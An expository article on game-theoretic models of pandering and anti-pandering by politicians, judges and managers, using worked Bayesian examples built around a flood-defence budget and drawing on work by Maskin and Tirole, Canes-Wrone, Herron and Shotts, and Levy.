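# Anti-pandering in elections: when politicians exaggerate or contradict expectations to look well informed

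## Politicians who know more than voters, and what pandering and anti-pandering mean

In the economic theory of elections, anti-pandering means that a politician who is better informed than the voters chooses a policy further from their expectations than that information justifies. Pandering is the opposite distortion, in which the politician chooses a policy closer to voters' expectations than the information justifies. Economists and political scientists study both with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people do and think, because in both cases the politician cares how voters will interpret the choice.

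The study of anti-pandering starts from the gap in information between politicians and voters. Maskin and Tirole, in *The Politician and the Judge*, give two reasons for this gap. Officials specialise in public decisions, so they usually have more experience and better information than the average citizen. They also have more reason to learn, since a single citizen in a large society has almost no chance of changing policy and can leave the learning to others. Joseph Schumpeter, an economist they cite, thought in 1942 that people put more disciplined effort into a game of bridge than into a political problem. Candidates can also draw on policy experts and think tanks (Kartik, Squintani and Tinn 2026, *Information Revelation in Constant-Sum Games*). The gap is a good argument for electing representatives, but it also makes them hard to judge, because voters have to assess a decision without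 knowing what the decision-maker knew.

### The shared set-up

Suppose a region has to decide how much to change its spending on flood defences. The best change for residents depends on a fact nobody observes directly, such as how fast the river is rising. Theorists call this fact the state, and a convenient measure of it is the policy that would be best for residents, which is 0 if the budget should stay as it is, positive if it should go up, and negative if it should go down. Voters begin with a belief about the state, called the prior. The popular policy is the one they would choose based on the prior alone, here 0. A politician then receives a signal, which is private and usually imperfect information about the state, such as a confidential estimate from engineers, and picks a policy. Voters see the policy but not the signal, draw what conclusions they can, and vote.

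In Maskin and Tirole's model, an incumbent chooses between two actions, and voters then keep her or replace her with someone new from the same pool. Voters may or may not learn before the vote whether the action was right. In Kartik and colleagues' model, two candidates each receive a signal and commit to platforms at the same time. A single voter, who represents the median of the electorate, elects one of them, and the winner carries out the promised platform.

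Models also differ in what motivates politicians. In Kartik and colleagues' model, candidates care only about winning. In Maskin and Tirole's, officials value office itself, for the perks or the influence, but also want a legacy, which means having personally taken the action they think best. The value a politician places on holding office, apart from policy, is called the office benefit, and much depends on its size.

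### Working out the best policy

Everyone in these models revises beliefs by Bayes' rule. To find the new probability of a state, they multiply its prior probability by the probability of seeing the evidence if that state held, then divide by the sum of these products over all possible states.

Levy (2005), in *Careerist judges and the appeals process*, does this calculation for a judge who weighs earlier courts' decisions against her own reading of a case, and it also applies to the flood budget. Suppose the only options are to keep the budget or raise it, and voters believe with probability 0.7 that keeping it is right. The politician's engineers recommend raising it, and they are right 60% of the time. Multiplying each option's prior by the probability of that recommendation gives 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 for "keep" and 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for "raise", so "keep" still has a probability of 0.28/0.46,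 or about 61%. A politician who wants what is best for voters should therefore ignore the engineers. If the engineers are right 80% of the time, the products become 0.14 and 0.24, and "raise" has a probability of about 63%. In general, going against the prior is better for voters only when the signal is more likely to be right than the prior.

When policy can take any value, most of the theory uses normal distributions (bell curves), for which Bayes' rule reduces to a weighted average. Let the prior have mean 0 and precision *a*, where precision is one divided by the variance, so that a high *a* means voters are confident. Let the signal *s* equal the true state plus random noise of precision *b*. Voters lose the square of the distance between the policy and the state, which makes the best policy equal to the expected state:

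best policy = *s* × *b* / (*a* + *b*)

The politician should move policy part of the way from the voters' prior toward the signal, and further when the signal is more precise relative to the prior. With *a* = *b* = 1 and a signal of 1, the best policy is 0.5. If the engineers' signal were three times as precise (*b* = 3), the best policy would be 0.75. If the voters' prior were three times as precise instead (*a* = 3), it would be 0.25.

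### Unbiased policy, pandering and anti-pandering

Kartik and colleagues define a strategy as a policy for every signal the politician might receive, and call it unbiased if it always selects this best estimate. A strategy is pandering if the policy after any nonzero signal is either 0 or between 0 and the unbiased policy, and the policy after a signal of 0 is 0. It is anti-pandering if the policy is above the unbiased one after every positive signal and below it after every negative one. A policy is more extreme than another if it is further from the prior mean.

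In the running example (*a* = *b* = 1, *s* = 1) the unbiased policy is 0.5, so a politician who chooses 0.3 panders and one who chooses 0.7 anti-panders. Even the unbiased policy, which is best for voters, leaves an expected loss of 0.5 because the signal is noisy. A distortion adds its square to that loss, so policies of 0.3 and 0.7 both give an expected loss of 0.54. Ignoring the signal (a policy of 0) or taking it at face value (a policy of 1) raises the loss to 0.75. Since voters lose equally from pandering and anti-pandering of the same size, which of the two politicians choose has to come from their incentives.

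Pandering and anti-pandering describe how a policy compares with the information behind it, so a policy far from public opinion need not be anti-pandering. After a signal of 3, the unbiased policy is 1.5, a large increase that most residents did not expect but would want if they had read the engineers' estimate. Likewise, a politician who leaves the budget alone after a signal of 0 is not pandering. Voters see only the policy, and an increase of 1.5 might come from an honest politician with a signal of 3, or from one with a signal of 2 who exaggerated the unbiased policy of 1 by half. Classifying a real decision therefore requires knowing what the politician knew, which is a serious obstacle for field research.

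Some behaviour is neither pandering nor anti-pandering. For example, a politician who cuts the budget to −0.2 after a signal of 1 has moved past the popular policy to the side opposite the signal. Neither term describes a strategy that exaggerates small signals and understates large ones, although it is natural to apply the terms to each signal separately.

*Information Revelation and (Anti-)Pandering in Elections* (Kartik, Squintani and Tinn, 2012) did not count a politician who chooses 0 whatever the signal as pandering, because such a policy conveys nothing to voters. The 2026 version of the paper does, and calls it "full pandering". Maskin and Tirole use the same phrase for an official who takes the popular action regardless of what she knows.

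With only two policies available, a politician cannot choose a bolder version of the unpopular one, so exaggeration can appear only as choosing it too often. The politician whose engineers are right 60% of the time, and who raises the budget on their advice, anti-panders, because that choice is right about 39% of the time and the alternative would have been right 61% of the time. The politician with the 80% engineers who does the same thing is unbiased, but a two-policy model cannot show whether that politician would have liked to go further. Kartik and colleagues make this point against an earlier model of two competing candidates, by Heidhues and Lagerlöf, which has two policies, two states and two possible signals and in which candidates may have an incentive to pander. Where the two models reach different conclusions, part of the difference may come from the policies they allow.

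The benchmark is also one politician's information, not everyone's combined information. If two politicians each received a signal of 1 from independent sources, each would want a policy of 0.5 based on their own signal, but about 0.67 if they pooled what they knew. This difference leads to the equilibrium in which two competing candidates both exaggerate.

Politicians can also adopt policies more extreme than voters want for reasons unrelated to private information. A candidate may hold strong views and be unsure where voters stand. Others take extreme positions to turn out their supporters or attract campaign contributions, and Kartik and colleagues list several further explanations. In over-pandering, a politician goes past what voters want in order to prove loyalty to them. Anti-pandering in the strict sense means only that the policy lies beyond the unbiased one, on the side away from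 the popular policy. The reason a politician would choose such a policy needs a separate argument in each model.

### What voters doubt: ability and congruence

In most models, the incentive to pander or anti-pander comes from voters' uncertainty about either the politician's ability, meaning how accurate the politician's information is, or congruence, meaning whether the politician wants the same policies as voters. Reputation is the probability that voters assign to the politician being able, or congruent, after seeing the policy.

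Voters may doubt an official's congruence. In Maskin and Tirole's model, a congruent official has the voters' preferences and a noncongruent one has the opposite preferences, while both know exactly which action is best. Suppose voters think an official is congruent with probability 0.6 and the popular action is right with probability 0.7, and every official takes the action she prefers. A congruent official then takes the popular action 70% of the time, and a noncongruent one 30% of the time. By Bayes' rule, an official's reputation rises from 0.6 to about 0.78 if she takes the popular action and falls to about 0.39 if she takes the unpopular one. A congruent official therefore loses reputation when she takes the unpopular action, even though she knows it is right.

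Better-informed politicians who choose honestly respond more strongly to evidence. In the normal model, a politician with *b* = 3 moves the budget by 0.75 for each unit of signal, and one with *b* = 1 moves it by 0.5. Better-informed politicians therefore stray further from the popular policy on average. With *a* = 1, the standard deviation of their policies is about 0.87, against 0.71 for the others. Voters who understand this have some reason to take a bold policy as a sign of knowledge. But doubt about ability does not by itself determine whether politicians pander or anti-pander. Kartik and colleagues note that most models of politicians who want a reputation, whether for competence or for shared preferences, have highlighted pandering, and that anti-pandering appears in a smaller group. In their own model, voters have no doubts about either quality, because everyone knows that the two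 candidates are equally well informed and want only to win.

Real voters may be unsure of both a politician's competence and his policy preferences. In *Delegates or trustees*, Fox and Shotts analyse politicians who differ in both. Voters who care most about competence encourage an incumbent to act as a trustee, who follows his own judgement, while voters who care most about shared preferences encourage him to act as a delegate, who does what his constituents would have done. Fox and Shotts find that voters are most likely to select on competence when there is little uncertainty about what politicians want.

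### Equilibrium

What voters infer from a policy depends on how they think politicians behave, and how politicians behave depends on what voters will infer. An equilibrium is a set of strategies and beliefs in which nobody gains by deviating and voters' beliefs follow by Bayes' rule from the strategies politicians actually use. To check whether some behaviour can be an equilibrium, a theorist supposes that voters expect it, works out how they would vote, and asks whether politicians facing those votes would still behave that way. The behaviour of the officials who simply followed their preferences is not an equilibrium if they care enough about office, because voters would re-elect only those who took the popular action, and an official who knew this would switch to it. Bayes' rule does not determine what voters believe after seeing a policy that nobody chooses in equilibrium, so the theorist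 has some freedom in specifying those beliefs, and a model can have several equilibria. In Kartik and colleagues' model, for instance, there is always an equilibrium in which both candidates ignore their signals and propose 0.

### Where the words come from

The idea of looking able by defying expectations came to elections from the study of firms and experts. Economists had modeled career concerns, where managers make choices partly to persuade the market that they are good at their jobs; Levy cites work by Holmström, by Scharfstein and Stein, and by Zwiebel. *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (Prendergast and Stole, 1996) studies a manager who invests in a project over time and wants to appear a fast learner. He exaggerates his own information at first, but later becomes too conservative to change course when new information arrives. *Herding over the career* (Avery and Chevalier,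 1999) finds that managers with no private knowledge of their own ability follow one another, or "herd", while managers who know enough about it "anti-herd". *Anti-herding and strategic consultation* (Levy, 2004) uses the term "anti-herding" for contradicting public information too much, whether that information is the prior or other people's recommendations.

Kartik and colleagues put "(Anti-)Pandering" in the title of their 2012 paper and cited earlier models of anti-pandering by Prendergast and Stole and by Levy. They called these models less directly related to their own because the distortion in them comes from a concern for reputation. The two candidates in their own model are not trying to build a reputation for ability. They exaggerate because a voter who learns from both platforms would elect the more extreme of two unbiased platforms. Anti-herding and anti-pandering overlap but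 are not the same. A politician who contradicts the voters' prior more than the evidence warrants is both anti-herding and anti-pandering. One who rejects an adviser's sound recommendation on a question where voters had no particular expectation is only anti-herding.

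## Pandering: choosing the popular policy against one's own information

In *Leadership and Pandering* (2001), the political scientists Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Kenneth Shotts show why a poorly informed incumbent may try to look competent by choosing the policy voters already think best. In *Voter Attention and Electoral Accountability* (2022), Devdariani and Hirsch restate the model in a simple form that fits the flood budget.

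### A poorly informed incumbent's choice

There are two terms of office with an election between them. In each term the officeholder either keeps the flood budget or raises it, and only one of these is right. Voters believe that keeping it is right with probability 0.7, so "keep" is the popular policy. Every politician knows whether his own ability is high or low. A high-ability politician always finds out which policy is right. A low-ability politician relies on the better engineers from the earlier example, who are right 80% of the time, so voters would want him to follow the engineers' advice. Voters cannot observe ability, but they think the incumbent has high ability with probability 0.5 and have a similar estimate for the challenger.

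An officeholder gains 1 from choosing the right policy and nothing from choosing a wrong one or being out of office. He values second-term gains at 0.9 of first-term gains, and re-election matters to him because it lets him choose again. Devdariani and Hirsch treat these payoffs as shorthand for a politician who cares about both policy and office. Suppose for now that voters cannot learn before the election whether the first policy was right.

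If every incumbent follows his information, high-ability incumbents keep the budget 70% of the time, which is how often that is the right policy. Low-ability incumbents keep it only 62% of the time (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2), because they raise it by mistake more often than they keep it by mistake. By Bayes' rule, the incumbent's reputation rises from 0.5 to 0.53 if he keeps the budget and falls to 0.44 if he raises it. Choosing the popular policy therefore suggests higher ability, although in the normal model of the previous section better-informed politicians strayed further from voters' expectations. The models differ because a low-ability politician in the normal model discounts his weak signal and stays close to the prior, whereas here he acts on it in full. If his engineers were less reliable than the prior, choosing the popular policy would instead suggest lower ability.

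Now suppose the challenger also has high ability with probability 0.5. Voters who expect honest behaviour will re-elect an incumbent who keeps the budget and replace one who raises it. A low-ability incumbent whose engineers recommend raising it believes they are right with probability 0.63. If he follows their advice, he can expect 0.63 in this term and then loses office. If he keeps the budget, he can expect only 0.37 in this term, but he wins a second term worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which brings the total to 1.09. In general, he has a reason to pander when

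value of a second term > P(unpopular policy is right) − P(popular policy is right),

where both probabilities take his signal into account. In the example the left side is 0.72 and the right side is 0.26. His engineers would have to be right more than 97% of the time before honesty paid. A high-ability incumbent never panders, because he would give up a certain gain of 1 now for at most 0.9 later.

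### Ahead, level or behind

Voters who understand these incentives discount the popular policy, which limits pandering in equilibrium but doesn't end it. If low-ability incumbents always pandered, only high-ability ones would ever raise the budget. Raising it would then prove ability, and low-ability incumbents would want to do it too. If nobody pandered, keeping the budget unchanged would again be a sign of ability, and low-ability incumbents would gain by pandering. The equilibrium lies in between. The low-ability incumbent ignores his engineers just often enough to make voters indifferent between him and the challenger after one of the two policies, and voters then split their support in the proportion that makes him indifferent between following his engineers and ignoring them.

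How often the incumbent panders depends on the challenger's strength. The table shows this for the flood budget, with the incumbent's reputation fixed at 0.5.

| Chance that the challenger has high ability | Voters re-elect after "keep" | Voters re-elect after "raise" | Low-ability incumbent ignores advice to raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 (incumbent far ahead) | always | always | never |
| 0.47 (slightly ahead) | always | 63% of the time | 11% of the time |
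| 0.50 (level) | 37 points more often than after "raise" | 37 points less often than after "keep" | 21% of the time |
| 0.51 (slightly behind) | 37% of the time | never | 14% of the time |
| 0.60 (far behind) | never | never | never |

An incumbent who is far ahead or far behind follows his information, because his choice of policy cannot change the result of the election. Incumbents pander most when the candidates are level. Even then, in this example, pandering lowers the chance that the first policy is right by only about one percentage point, from 90% to 89%. Half of all incumbents never pander, and the others cannot do it often, because choosing the unpopular policy would then become a sign of ability.

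Shotts draws the same conclusion about close contests in an interview with Chipman (2016) in *Political Machinations*, saying that tight races make him "really worried for policymaking". Snyder (2011) recounts his historical example of pandering, which comes from Earl Warren's difficult 1950 campaign for re-election as governor of California. Warren's opponent made an issue of alleged Communist influence, and Warren proposed the Levering Act, which required all state employees to swear that they were not members of the Communist party. Seven months earlier he had denounced a similar oath for the faculty of the University of California. According to Shotts, Warren's later writings show that he knew the act violated the spirit of the First Amendment and would probably be ineffective, which is some evidence that he had not sincerely changed his mind.

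Voters sometimes learn the result of a policy before they vote, which weakens the incentive to pander. When the race is close, they re-elect an incumbent who made the popular choice unless they learn that it was wrong, and they re-elect one who made the unpopular choice only if they learn that it was right. Shotts calls this an "asymmetric burden of proof". If voters have a 30% chance of learning the result, the low-ability incumbent whose engineers advise raising the budget expects to be re-elected with probability 0.81 if he keeps it and 0.19 if he raises it, so he still gains from pandering. Once the chance of learning the result passes about one half, he does better by following the engineers, even if voters treat the popular policy as favorable evidence about him, because he is more likely to be right and voters are likely to find out.

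Shotts told Chipman that a newly elected leader can choose an unpopular policy and wait for the public to see that it works, while a leader close to an election is less likely to have time for this. He suggests that this may be why politicians who know the economic case for free trade support it less during election seasons. The model predicts this pattern, but so would models in which politicians simply try harder to please voters as the vote approaches.

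### Fake leadership

Shotts calls it "true leadership" when an incumbent chooses an unpopular policy that he believes is right. Canes-Wrone, Herron and Shotts also found conditions for "fake leadership", in which an incumbent chooses an unpopular policy that he believes is wrong. This can happen because voters may be more likely to learn the results of the unpopular policy than of the popular one. For example, a large increase in the flood budget might attract press investigations, while an unchanged budget would not.

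A low-ability incumbent is slightly too weak to win with the popular policy, and his engineers agree with voters that the budget should stay as it is. If he keeps it, nobody examines the result and he loses. If he raises it, voters will find out whether that was right, and if it was, they will take him for a high-ability politician and may reelect him. He therefore raises it despite his own information, hoping that it succeeds by accident. Devdariani and Hirsch describe such a choice as a gamble for resurrection.

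Raising the budget is a worthwhile gamble only when the incumbent is very unsure which policy is right. In the example so far, voters' expectations and the engineers' advice together imply that keeping the budget is right with probability 0.90. Even if success guaranteed re-election, raising it would bring him only 0.17 in expectation, against 0.90 for keeping it. Suppose instead that voters think keeping the budget is right with probability only 0.52, and the engineers are right only 55% of the time. Keeping it is then right with probability 0.57, and brings him 0.57. Raising it brings 0.43 this term and, if it succeeds, a second term, for an expected total of up to 0.64. A politician who valued office for its own sake would take the gamble at worse odds.

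Fake leadership is anti-pandering as this field defines it. The voters' prior and the politician's signal both favour the popular policy, so the unbiased choice is to keep the budget, but the incumbent goes against voters' expectations and chooses the unpopular policy. The motive differs from that of a politician who chooses a bold policy to look well informed, because voters still take the unpopular policy by itself as a bad sign. The incumbent chooses it only because voters may then discover that it succeeded.

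Devdariani (2022), in *Agency Problems in Political Science*, defines fake leadership as a bias towards the policy that voters did not expect to favour. Devdariani concludes that it does not occur when voters themselves decide which policies are worth the effort of checking, and that it requires some other reason for voters to learn more about one policy than another.

### Pandering to look congruent

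In Maskin and Tirole's model, voters are unsure whether an official shares their preferences. In the earlier example, taking the unpopular action lowers an official's reputation from 0.6 to 0.39. Whether officials follow their own preferences despite this loss depends on how much they want to stay in office.

Maskin and Tirole measure the strength of an official's office motive with a ratio. She gets a benefit *G*, her legacy, from taking her preferred action, and a further benefit *R*, in perks or influence, from each term in office. A second term is worth *G* + *R*, discounted because it comes later, and the ratio is this discounted value divided by *G*. If it is below 1, she takes her preferred action now, even if she loses her job for it. If it is above 1, she takes whatever action keeps her in office. With a discount factor of 0.9, the ratio exceeds 1 when *R* is more than about a ninth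 of *G*.

When the ratio is above 1 and voters cannot learn the result before the election, every official takes the popular action regardless of her information and whether or not she agrees with voters, because she values a second term more than her preferred action. This full pandering is more extreme than anything in the model of Canes-Wrone, Herron and Shotts, in which high-ability incumbents always act on their information.

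The objection that voters would see through pandering is therefore harder to answer in this model. Every official takes the popular action, so voters learn nothing from it. An incumbent's reputation stays at 0.6, the same as that of a new official from the same pool, so voters have no reason to prefer either, and it is not obvious why they should reward the popular action. The model also has an equilibrium in which every official takes the unpopular action and voters re-elect only those who do.

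Maskin and Tirole answer by adding a small share of officials who care little about office and always follow their own preferences. Suppose they make up 5% of the pool. If all the other officials take the popular action, only these few ever take the unpopular one, and those who do are congruent with probability 0.39, so voters replace them. The reputation of an official who takes the popular action rises slightly, from 0.6 to about 0.605, which gives voters a reason to re-elect her. The sincere officials also rule out the rival equilibrium, in which all the others take the unpopular action. An official who took the popular action would then be congruent with probability 0.78, so voters would re-elect her, and officials who wanted to stay in office would switch to it. A few sincere officials are therefore enough to make voters reward popular choices, even if voters learn nothing from what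 the other officials do.

The model also has equilibria in which officials choose between the two actions at random. Maskin and Tirole exclude these by requiring officials with identical preferences to behave identically, so how strongly the model predicts full pandering depends partly on whether one accepts that requirement.

### Elected officials, judges or a direct vote

Pandering of this kind defeats the purpose of having a representative, since voters could have chosen the popular action themselves. Maskin and Tirole compare three ways of making one decision in each of two terms. Voters can decide directly by referendum, elect a politician who must seek re-election, or leave the matter to an official they cannot remove. Maskin and Tirole call this official a judge, but the analysis also covers appointed bureaucrats with secure jobs. The table gives the expected number of right decisions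 out of two when the popular action is right with probability 0.7 and voters learn nothing about results before the election.

| Who decides | 60% of officials are congruent | 80% of officials are congruent |
|---|---|---|
| Voters, by referendum | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| Judge | 1.20 | 1.60 |
| Politician with a strong office motive | 1.30 | 1.50 |
| Politician with a weak office motive | 1.30 | 1.66 |

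A politician with a strong office motive always ranks between a referendum and a judge. In her first term she does what a referendum would have done, and in her second she acts like a judge because she no longer faces an election. One of the alternatives is therefore better. The judge is better if officials are more likely to be congruent than the popular action is to be right, and the referendum is better if the reverse is true.

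A politician with a weak office motive is always better than a judge. She makes the same first-term decisions as a judge would, so the prospect of an election does not improve her behaviour, but voters can use those decisions to remove officials who probably do not share their preferences. A referendum can still be better if voters have a good idea of the right action.

Maskin and Tirole conclude that officials are less likely to pander on decisions that matter greatly to their legacy, such as whether to go to war, so such decisions suit politicians better than judges, although a direct vote may be better still. They add that politicians should have more discretion than judges, because politicians' decisions give voters information they can use at the next election.

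Judges are better suited than politicians to technical decisions. Suppose an official has to pay to find out which action is right. The information is useful to a judge whenever it would lead her to take the unpopular action. A politician who took that action would lose her job, so the information is worth less to her. If her office motive is 0.5, she would pay at most half what a judge would, and if it is 1 or more, she would pay nothing. She may spend money on opinion polls instead, because she needs to know which action is popular.

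The case for elections is stronger if voters may learn before the vote whether the action was right. Suppose a second term is worth twice as much to an official as taking her preferred action now (an office motive of 2). Full pandering can then persist only if the chance of learning the result is 25% or less. If the chance is above 50%, there is an equilibrium in which every official takes the right action in the first term, including those who would rather not. Maskin and Tirole call this "forward-looking pandering", because officials try to please voters who will later know the facts, but in this report's terms the policy is unbiased. Since noncongruent officials also take the right action, voters can't identify them from their first-term choices. At intermediate chances, congruent officials take the right action, and noncongruent officials sometimes imitate them when the right action is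 also the popular one.

Maskin and Tirole consider campaign promises by candidates who know which action will be right in the second term and must keep any promise they make. If candidates will promise anything to win, they pander in the second term as well. If they promise only what they want to do, and most candidates are congruent, voters can work out the right action from what most candidates promise. With enough candidates, voters almost always choose correctly.

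Judges also have an advantage when the majority's preferences may harm a minority. Maskin and Tirole suppose that both groups know what they want, but that it is uncertain whether the majority's gain outweighs the minority's loss. A referendum always gives the majority its way, and so does a politician with a strong office motive in her first term. A judge is best if the majority's choice is likely to do more harm than good, a referendum is best if this is unlikely, and a politician with a weak office motive is best in between. They read the United States Constitution as sorting decisions along these lines. When a decision touches a constitutional guarantee, a minority may be at risk, so the decision goes to the federal courts, whose judges do not face elections. Other decisions stay with elected officials.

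## Contradicting what voters expect in order to look able

An official whom voters cannot remove, like Maskin and Tirole's judge, has no reason to pander to them, but she may still want a promotion or the respect of her peers. In *Anti-herding and strategic consultation*, Levy finds that this ambition makes such officials contradict prior expectations or an adviser too often.

### Why contradiction looks like ability

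Levy's decision maker wants to make the right decision and to have a reputation for ability. She has private information and knows how accurate it is. The evaluator she wants to impress knows the prior, sees her decision and eventually learns whether it was right, but never sees her information or its accuracy.

Levy's later paper on judges has a version of this case simple enough to calculate. Earlier courts' decisions point to one ruling and are right with probability, say, 0.7. Each judge also reads the case herself, and her ability is the probability that her reading is right. Abilities are spread evenly between 0.5, a coin toss, and 1. If a judge only wanted the right ruling, and nobody could appeal, she would contradict the earlier courts when her reading disagreed with them and her ability was above 0.7.

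Suppose evaluators expect judges to follow this honest pattern. Only able judges would then contradict earlier courts, so evaluators would treat contradiction as a sign of ability. They would estimate the average ability of judges who contradicted and turned out to be wrong at 0.80, and of judges who followed and turned out to be right at 0.75. Any judge who cared only about her reputation would therefore contradict, so the honest pattern cannot be an equilibrium. As less able judges also start to contradict, contradiction becomes a weaker sign of ability. In equilibrium, the least able judge who contradicts has an ability of about 0.54.

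| Ruling and result | Estimated ability if only judges above 0.7 contradict | Estimated ability in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicts earlier courts, right | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Contradicts earlier courts, wrong | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Follows earlier courts, right | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Follows earlier courts, wrong | 0.64 | 0.65 |

In equilibrium, judges still benefit from being right, so the least able judges don't contradict earlier courts, since they would probably be wrong. But a judge with an ability between 0.54 and 0.7 contradicts the earlier courts whenever her own reading differs from theirs, even though she thinks they are more likely to be right. About a third of all judges fall in this range.

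The distortion is worst when public information is most reliable. Levy shows that, however reliable earlier decisions are, every judge with an ability above 0.625 contradicts them when her own reading of the case differs. If those decisions are right 99% of the time, a judge with an ability of 0.65 who rules against them has about a 2% chance of being right. This result assumes that judges care only about reputation. If a judge also cares about the right outcome, the ability cutoff above which she contradicts earlier decisions lies between the careerist's and the efficient judge's.

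### When reputation favours the unpopular policy

The low-ability incumbent in the previous section also knew his own ability and wanted to look able, yet he pandered. An example with invented numbers shows why such a politician might pander in one case and contradict voters in another. The popular policy is right with probability 0.6. Half of politicians know which policy is right, and the other half, the weak ones, have a signal that is sometimes wrong. Voters see the choice but judge the politician before they learn the result. The table shows politicians' reputations when all of them choose honestly.

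| Accuracy of a weak politician's signal | Weak politician's honest choice | Reputation after the popular policy | Reputation after the unpopular policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | whatever the signal favours | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 0.55 | always the popular policy | 0.375 | 1 |

With an accuracy of 0.7, weak politicians choose the popular policy 54% of the time and able ones 60%. As with the flood budget, the popular policy is the better sign of ability, so politicians who want to look able have a reason to pander.

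A weak politician whose signal has an accuracy of 0.55 still thinks the popular policy is right with probability 0.55 (0.27/0.49) when that signal contradicts the prior. If she is honest, she therefore chooses the popular policy whatever her signal. Only able politicians then choose the unpopular policy, so choosing it proves ability, and politicians can improve their reputations by contradicting what voters expect.

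Defying voters' expectations makes a politician look able when a poorly informed politician would honestly follow the prior, which happens when her signal is less reliable than the prior. In the flood-budget version of Canes-Wrone, Herron and Shotts's model, the low-ability incumbent's engineers were right 80% of the time and the prior was 0.7, so his honest choice was to follow the engineers. Some of the judges in Levy's model have hardly any private information, and if they are honest they always follow the earlier courts.

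If only able politicians chose the unpopular policy, choosing it would earn a reputation of 1, so weak politicians would choose it too. Suppose a politician values a reputation of 1, compared with 0, as much as choosing the right policy for certain. In equilibrium, about 63% of weak politicians whose signal contradicts the prior choose the unpopular policy. This lowers the reputation from choosing it to 0.57, compared with 0.46 for the popular policy, and the difference just offsets the lower chance of being right. Weak politicians choose the right policy 57% of the time, compared with 60% if they always chose the one they thought more likely to be right.

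In Levy's model, the evaluator learns the truth. In the illustration, politicians still have an incentive to contradict expectations when voters learn the result and expect honest choices. With an accuracy of 0.55, a politician earns a reputation of 1 if she chooses the unpopular policy and is right, 0.5 if she chooses the popular policy and is right, and 0 if she is wrong. A weak politician with a contrary signal therefore expects a reputation of 0.45 from the unpopular policy and 0.28 from the popular one. With an accuracy of 0.7, both policies earn the same reputation (0.59) when they are right, so the incentive to pander disappears.

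### Refusing free advice

Levy also finds that some decision makers choose to act alone even when advice is freely available. Suppose that, in the illustration with an accuracy of 0.55, politicians can ask an adviser who is right 80% of the time, and voters can see them ask. A politician who already knows the answer gains nothing by asking. A weak one would raise her chance of choosing correctly from 60% to 80%, but if voters believe that only weak politicians need advice, her reputation would fall to 0. If she doesn't ask and chooses the popular policy, her reputation is 0.375. A weak politician who values reputation as much as being right therefore doesn't ask, even though her chance of being right is 20 percentage points lower without advice.

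*Strategic Consultation in the Presence of Career Concerns* (2000), an earlier version of Levy's paper, obtains the same result even when the politician and the adviser do not compete for wages or a future job. There is also experimental evidence of the fear of looking incompetent. *Reputational Concerns and Advice-Seeking at Work* (2023) reports an online experiment with 2,521 white-collar professionals, which found a sizeable and inefficient drop in advice-seeking when others could see it.

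If a decision maker does consult advisers, she may not get a frank answer. Levy's advisers distort their recommendations even when they care only about the outcome, because they expect the decision maker to contradict too much. Suppose an adviser finds evidence for raising the flood budget that is too weak to outweigh the voters' prior. If he reports it, a politician who wants to defy expectations may raise the budget anyway, so he would do better to tell her to leave it as it is. She then loses evidence that could have mattered when combined with her own, and she has less reason to ask him next time.

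Catonini and Stepanov (2023), in *Reputation and Information Aggregation*, dispute that concern for reputation can only harm advice. The advisers in their model also want to look competent, and none of them knows their own ability. Suppose one answer has a prior probability of 0.8 and each adviser's signal is right 70% of the time. An adviser whose signal points to the other answer still thinks the first is more likely to be right, so he recommends it to avoid looking wrong. A decision maker who always asks for advice therefore learns nothing.

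If she asks only when her own signal contradicts the prior, the advisers learn from her question that the matter is in doubt. Their belief in the prior falls from 0.8 to about 0.63, low enough that an adviser with a contrary signal will report it. In Catonini and Stepanov's model, a moderate concern for reputation produces this behaviour, because a decision maker whose signal agrees with the prior likes to show it by not asking. If the concern is too strong, Levy's problem returns and decision makers fail to ask when they should.

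### Herding and what people know about themselves

Concern for reputation can also make people imitate one another. In *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990), two managers decide in turn whether to invest. Each is either smart and gets an informative signal, or dumb and gets pure noise, and neither knows which they are. Smart managers tend to make the same mistakes because their signals are correlated. If the second manager disagrees with the first, employers suspect that at least one of them is dumb, so she copies the first manager even when her own signal points the other way.

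Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, show that herding can occur without correlated signals. In the symmetric case of the model, a manager who does not know her own ability gains the same reputation from being right whether she invests or not. She therefore chooses the action more likely to prove right. Suppose investments succeed with probability 0.6, and the first manager has revealed a good signal by investing. If the second manager has a bad signal, the two signals cancel out, the probability of success returns to 0.6, and she invests. If success earns 1 and failure loses 2, the investment loses 0.2 on average, but the investors bear that loss, and her expected reputation depends only on the chance of success.

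This can reverse when politicians know their own ability. In the earlier illustration, half of politicians know the right policy and the others have a signal that is 55% accurate. If the prior is raised to 0.8 and politicians do not know which group they belong to, each expects her signal to be right 77.5% of the time. The prior is more reliable, so all of them choose the popular policy and voters learn nothing about ability. If politicians do know their group, the able ones choose the unpopular policy whenever it is right. Contradicting voters' expectations then becomes a sign of ability, which weak politicians want to copy. Avery and Chevalier find the same reversal among managers.

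Evidence from mutual funds gives some support to the premise that able people contradict more. A study summarised by the CFA Institute (2019) found that the funds most inclined to follow the institutional crowd trailed those most inclined to trade against it by 2.28% a year. The gap is consistent with skilled managers relying on their own information. It does not show that anyone contradicts the crowd too often, the distortion in Levy's model, and the contrarians' higher returns might suggest that they were right to trade against the crowd.

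### Rivals

People who know nothing about their own ability may also contradict others if they compete. Effinger and Polborn (2001), in *Herding and anti-herding*, assume that an expert is most valuable when no other expert is smart. If being the only smart expert is valuable enough, a second expert contradicts the first, because agreeing could at best show that both are smart.

Yoon (2007) obtains a similar result in *Effects of Asymmetric Payoffs and Information Cost in Sequential Information Revelation Games* by making the rewards explicit. Two forecasters with equally accurate signals predict in turn. Each earns 1 if both are right and loses 1 if both are wrong. A forecaster who alone is right earns more than 1, and one who alone is wrong loses more than 1. For example, the prize for being the only one right might be 3, the penalty for being the only one wrong 1.5, and each signal's accuracy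 0.55. If the second forecaster's signal agrees with the first forecast, she thinks that forecast is right with probability 0.6. Repeating it earns her 0.2 on average and contradicting it earns 0.3, so she contradicts a forecast that her own evidence supports. When the penalty exceeds the prize, she always copies the first forecast.

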